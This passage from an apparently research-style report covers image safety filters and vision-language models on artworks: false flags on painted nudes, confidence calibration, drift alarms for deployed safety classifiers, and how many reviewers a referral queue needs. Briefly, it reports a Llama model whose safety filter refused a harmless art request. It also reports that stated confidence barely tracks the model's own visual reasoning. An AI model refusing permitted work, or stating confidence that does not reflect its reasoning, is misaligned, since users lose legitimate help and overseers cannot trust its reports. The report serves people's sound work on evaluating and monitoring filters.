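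The removed works caused far more false alarms than the WikiArt nudes, and about two thirds of them are photographs or photorealistic drawings. This fits the oil-painting experiment, where a stronger style made filters less likely to flag a picture. That tendency reduces false alarms on painted nudes, but it also lets painted scenes of violence through. Selection may also explain why the removed works caused more false alarms, since a platform had already objected to each one.

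Flagging rates also vary by period and artist. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of female nudes made before 1800 but 21% of those made since 2000. All three filters flagged 11 of the 53 works by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova, compared with 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. An average error rate for "art" could therefore be far too low for one painter and too high for another.

Further training solved only part of the problem. After Riccio and colleagues trained the filters on WikiArt nudes and pornography, all three correctly classified more than 95% of new examples from those two collections, but only around 60% of the removed works. Private Detector's accuracy on the removed works fell by about 21 points. A filter that has learned one kind of art can still fail on another, and an operator who tested it only on WikiArt would have missed this.

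Riccio and colleagues used a CLIP model to compare each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Adult Material". It did better on art, classifying 85% of the removed works and 98% of the WikiArt nudes as safe, but it recognised 83% of the pornography, a smaller share than NudeNet or OpenNSFW2. The study reports the share of images each filter flagged but not the confidence scores, so it can't show whether a confidence threshold would have sent the wrongly flagged works to a person.

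Filters can also block harmless requests about art. *Speaking images* (2025) describes a Llama 3 model that refused to give a photograph a voice of its own and returned a message about violence instead. The paper attributes the refusal to the model's safety filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision.

### When the style changes the correct label

For safety filters, unlike object classifiers, a change of style can change the correct label. Riccio and colleagues count a painted nude as safe because it is art, while Qu and colleagues judge a picture by its content regardless of its form. A filter that flags the painting would therefore be wrong in the first study and correct in the second.

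*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) finds that Bluesky's "nudity" label covers fine-art photographs and life drawing as well as ordinary selfies. A separate label, "sexual-figurative", mainly covers anime and other drawn or digitally rendered characters.

Calibration is therefore relative to a policy. Suppose a filter flags 100 paintings with confidence 0.9, and 90 of them show nudity. If the policy forbids all nudity, the filter is calibrated on these paintings. If the policy allows nudity in art and 70 of the 90 are art, only 20 flags are correct and the filter is overconfident by 70 points. A temperature fitted under the first policy would leave the filter miscalibrated under the second.

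### Two kinds of confidence from models that answer in words

Large vision-language models take a picture and a question and write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, they assign a probability to every possible next token. Operators can calculate a confidence from these probabilities or prompt the model to write its confidence as a percentage.

For a multiple-choice question, the first method uses the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54, "B" 0.27 and "C" 0.09, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing by the letters' total of 0.90 gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the token confidence in "A" is 0.60. The same model might write that it is 90% sure, because it generates that percentage as text, which may not match the token probabilities.

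Token confidence is harder to define for free-form answers, because the model splits its probability among wordings of the same correct answer, such as "horse", "a horse" and "a brown pony". Some services also don't provide token probabilities, which leaves only the percentage the model states as its confidence.

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six sets of multiple-choice questions about ordinary images, diagrams and academic subjects. The table shows some of the results.

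| Model and question set | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | ECE, token | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.91 | 0.70 | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.74 | 0.59 | 28.4% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 0.90 | 0.46 | 4.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.72 | 35.5% | 47.7% |
| InternVL2.5-4B, MMMU-Pro | 0.32 | 0.78 | 39.5% | 28.4% |

On the general questions of MMBench and MMStar, token confidence is much better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. GPT-4o's stated percentages are slightly better calibrated, but less useful for choosing which answers to accept. On the hard academic questions of MMMU-Pro, the ranking can reverse, and InternVL's token confidence is higher for wrong answers than for right ones more often than not. So an operator can't rely on the same kind of confidence for every task.

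Dang and colleagues also combined the two kinds, which lowered GPT-4o's calibration error on MMBench to 1.9%. Their method shifts the average confidence to match the accuracy on labelled questions, so using it for art would again require labelled art.

A model's stated confidence may also depend little on how the model interpreted the picture. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment that changed parts of the model's written reasoning before it stated its confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the stated confidence in its visual analysis hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, the figure was 70% to 79%. If the same happens with drawings, a model could misread a sketch and still state its usual confidence.

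### What is known about sketches, cartoons and paintings

Searches found no study that measures token confidence or the confidence percentages models state on sketches, cartoons or paintings. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tests stated confidence on questions about images, videos and mathematics. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models expressed high certainty in wrong answers about degraded pictures. Degraded pictures are the nearest substitute for art, but throughout this report, results on damaged photographs have been a poor guide to results on art.

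The evidence about errors is better. In *SAVER*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2025) used style transfer to turn photographs with at least five objects into cartoons, video-game scenes, graffiti, paintings and sketches. They asked 13 models to describe each picture and counted the objects mentioned that weren't in it. The table shows these invented objects as a share of all objects mentioned.

| Model | Photograph | Cartoon | Graffiti | Painting | Sketch |
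|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.0% | 13.2% | 14.8% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

All 13 models invented a larger share of objects in every style than in the original photographs. GPT-4o and Gemini did worst on cartoons and hardly worse on sketches than on photographs. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors. The sketches were also made by restyling photographs rather than drawn by people.

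Li and colleagues found a possible warning sign inside two of the models. In the early layers, words for objects that were really in the picture were more strongly connected to parts of it than words for objects the model had invented. They used this signal to change the model's output, but did not test whether it could be used to decide which answers to refer for review. An operator would also need access to the model's inner layers to use it.

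Newer models still have trouble with drawings made by people. *Sketch-Omni* (2026) tested how well models locate objects in free-hand sketches. Qwen3-VL found 70% of the objects when its box had to overlap the correct one by at least half, but only 21% when the overlap had to be at least 90%. A model trained for sketches fell from 82% to 62%. So a general model may correctly answer "is there a horse?" and still be wrong about where the horse is, and a single confidence score for the whole reply would not show which part is less reliable.

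Accuracy also varies with the style of painting. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), GPT-5 correctly named the style of 88% of Northern Renaissance paintings but only 48% of Rococo ones. *CANVAS* (2026) points out that a model may describe famous works from memory. A confidence test that uses well-known paintings could therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be on unfamiliar images that users upload.

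Two related lines of research do measure uncertainty on art. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) studies models that match pictures with text but don't write replies. One of its comparison methods runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. Of the 10% of answers that varied least, 82% were right on ImageNet photographs, 91% on ImageNet-R and 73% on ImageNet-Sketch.

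In *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models*, Schneider and Bell (2026) estimate when artworks were made. They train a small separate model on the feature vectors of 4,800 works with known dates. It predicts a range of years meant to contain the true date 80% of the time, and they adjust the width of that range using works held out of training. The uncertainty estimate comes from this added model and the dated works, so it does not show how reliable a vision-language model's own confidence percentage would be.

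### Lessons from monitoring text filters

Researchers have examined confidence more closely in text filters than in image filters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the errors that text filters make with confidence above 90% and finds that some of the most accurate filters have unreliable confidence. Nobody seems to have published the same count for image filters on art, although it requires only a labelled test set and the filter's scores.

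*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested alarms on four text filters. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, and the alarm compared the filter's latest 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the run. The results can help an operator build and check an alarm, but they don't show how much art would affect an image filter.

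In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. All the other runs had false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. The mean delay ranged from 24 to 94 prompts depending on the filter and the kind of change.

The new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so even a perfect filter would have set off the alarm. The 86.8% therefore measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

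When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture from five sources, false alarms for one filter rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A website whose ordinary uploads include photographs, cartoons and memes therefore needs all of them in its reference set. In a simulation, the usual comparison of windows detected four out of five changes only when at least 20% of the prompts were new. A running total of small deviations detected a change when only 4% were new, but took about 930 prompts to do so. This method could suit a website that receives a small, steady share of paintings among photographs.

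Leong also tried to repair conformal prediction after an alarm by giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new prompts. This raised the hit rate on paraphrased prompts from 40% to 79% for one filter, DeBERTa, against a target of 90%, but had almost no effect for the other three. The weights came from a program trained to tell old prompts from new ones. With thousands of features, it separated them perfectly, so every labelled example received the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting.

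Reducing the features to 32 dimensions raised the hit rate on one kind of change from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the repair failed again for both. Photographs and sketches are also very easy to tell apart, so an image version could fail in the same way. If the weights are all equal, the repair has had no effect, so an operator can check for this failure by looking at them.

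### Sending pictures to people

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that none of the methods it studied reaches "deployable coverage", and that these methods should complement human oversight where the stakes are high. This leaves open how well people judge the images they are given.

People are usually good at recognising objects in unfamiliar styles, as the experiment with conflicting outlines and textures showed. Judging whether a picture breaks a rule is harder. Agreement between Qu and colleagues' annotators was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators could not decide on a label for 13% of the web images and 29% of the generated ones, for example because a picture was blurry or its text unreadable. Riccio and colleagues' pictures do not yet have a human score to compare the filters with, though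 they suggest measuring how well people distinguish artistic from pornographic nudity.

A filter can also refer more pictures than reviewers can check. In an invented example, a website receives 20,000 photographs a day, and its filter refers 5% of them. Two reviewers who each check 500 pictures a day can handle the resulting 1,000. Then a tenth of the uploads become artworks, and the filter refers 60% of those. The reviewers now receive 900 photographs and 1,200 artworks a day, more than twice what they can check. After a week, 7,700 pictures are waiting.

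Suppose the filter gets 800 of the 2,000 daily artworks wrong and refers 640 of these errors to reviewers, who are wrong about one artwork in ten. The table compares a team that checks everything with one that checks 1,000 randomly chosen referrals and keeps the filter's answer for the rest.

| Daily errors on artworks | Everything checked | Only 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without referral | 160 | 160 |
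| Reviewers' mistakes | 120 | 57 |
| Referred but never checked | 0 | 335 |
| Total | 280 | 552 |

The filter and its threshold are the same in both columns, but errors almost double because the team is too small. An operator who expects a new style therefore has to plan for more reviewers, longer waits or more errors.

Adding reviewers would not catch the 160 errors that the filter accepted with high confidence. To find those, someone also has to check a sample of accepted pictures. In this example, the filter wrongly accepted 20% of the artworks it let through, so a random sample of 50 accepted artworks would contain about ten errors. But a random sample of 50 from all accepted uploads would contain only about two artworks, so the operator needs to sample art separately.
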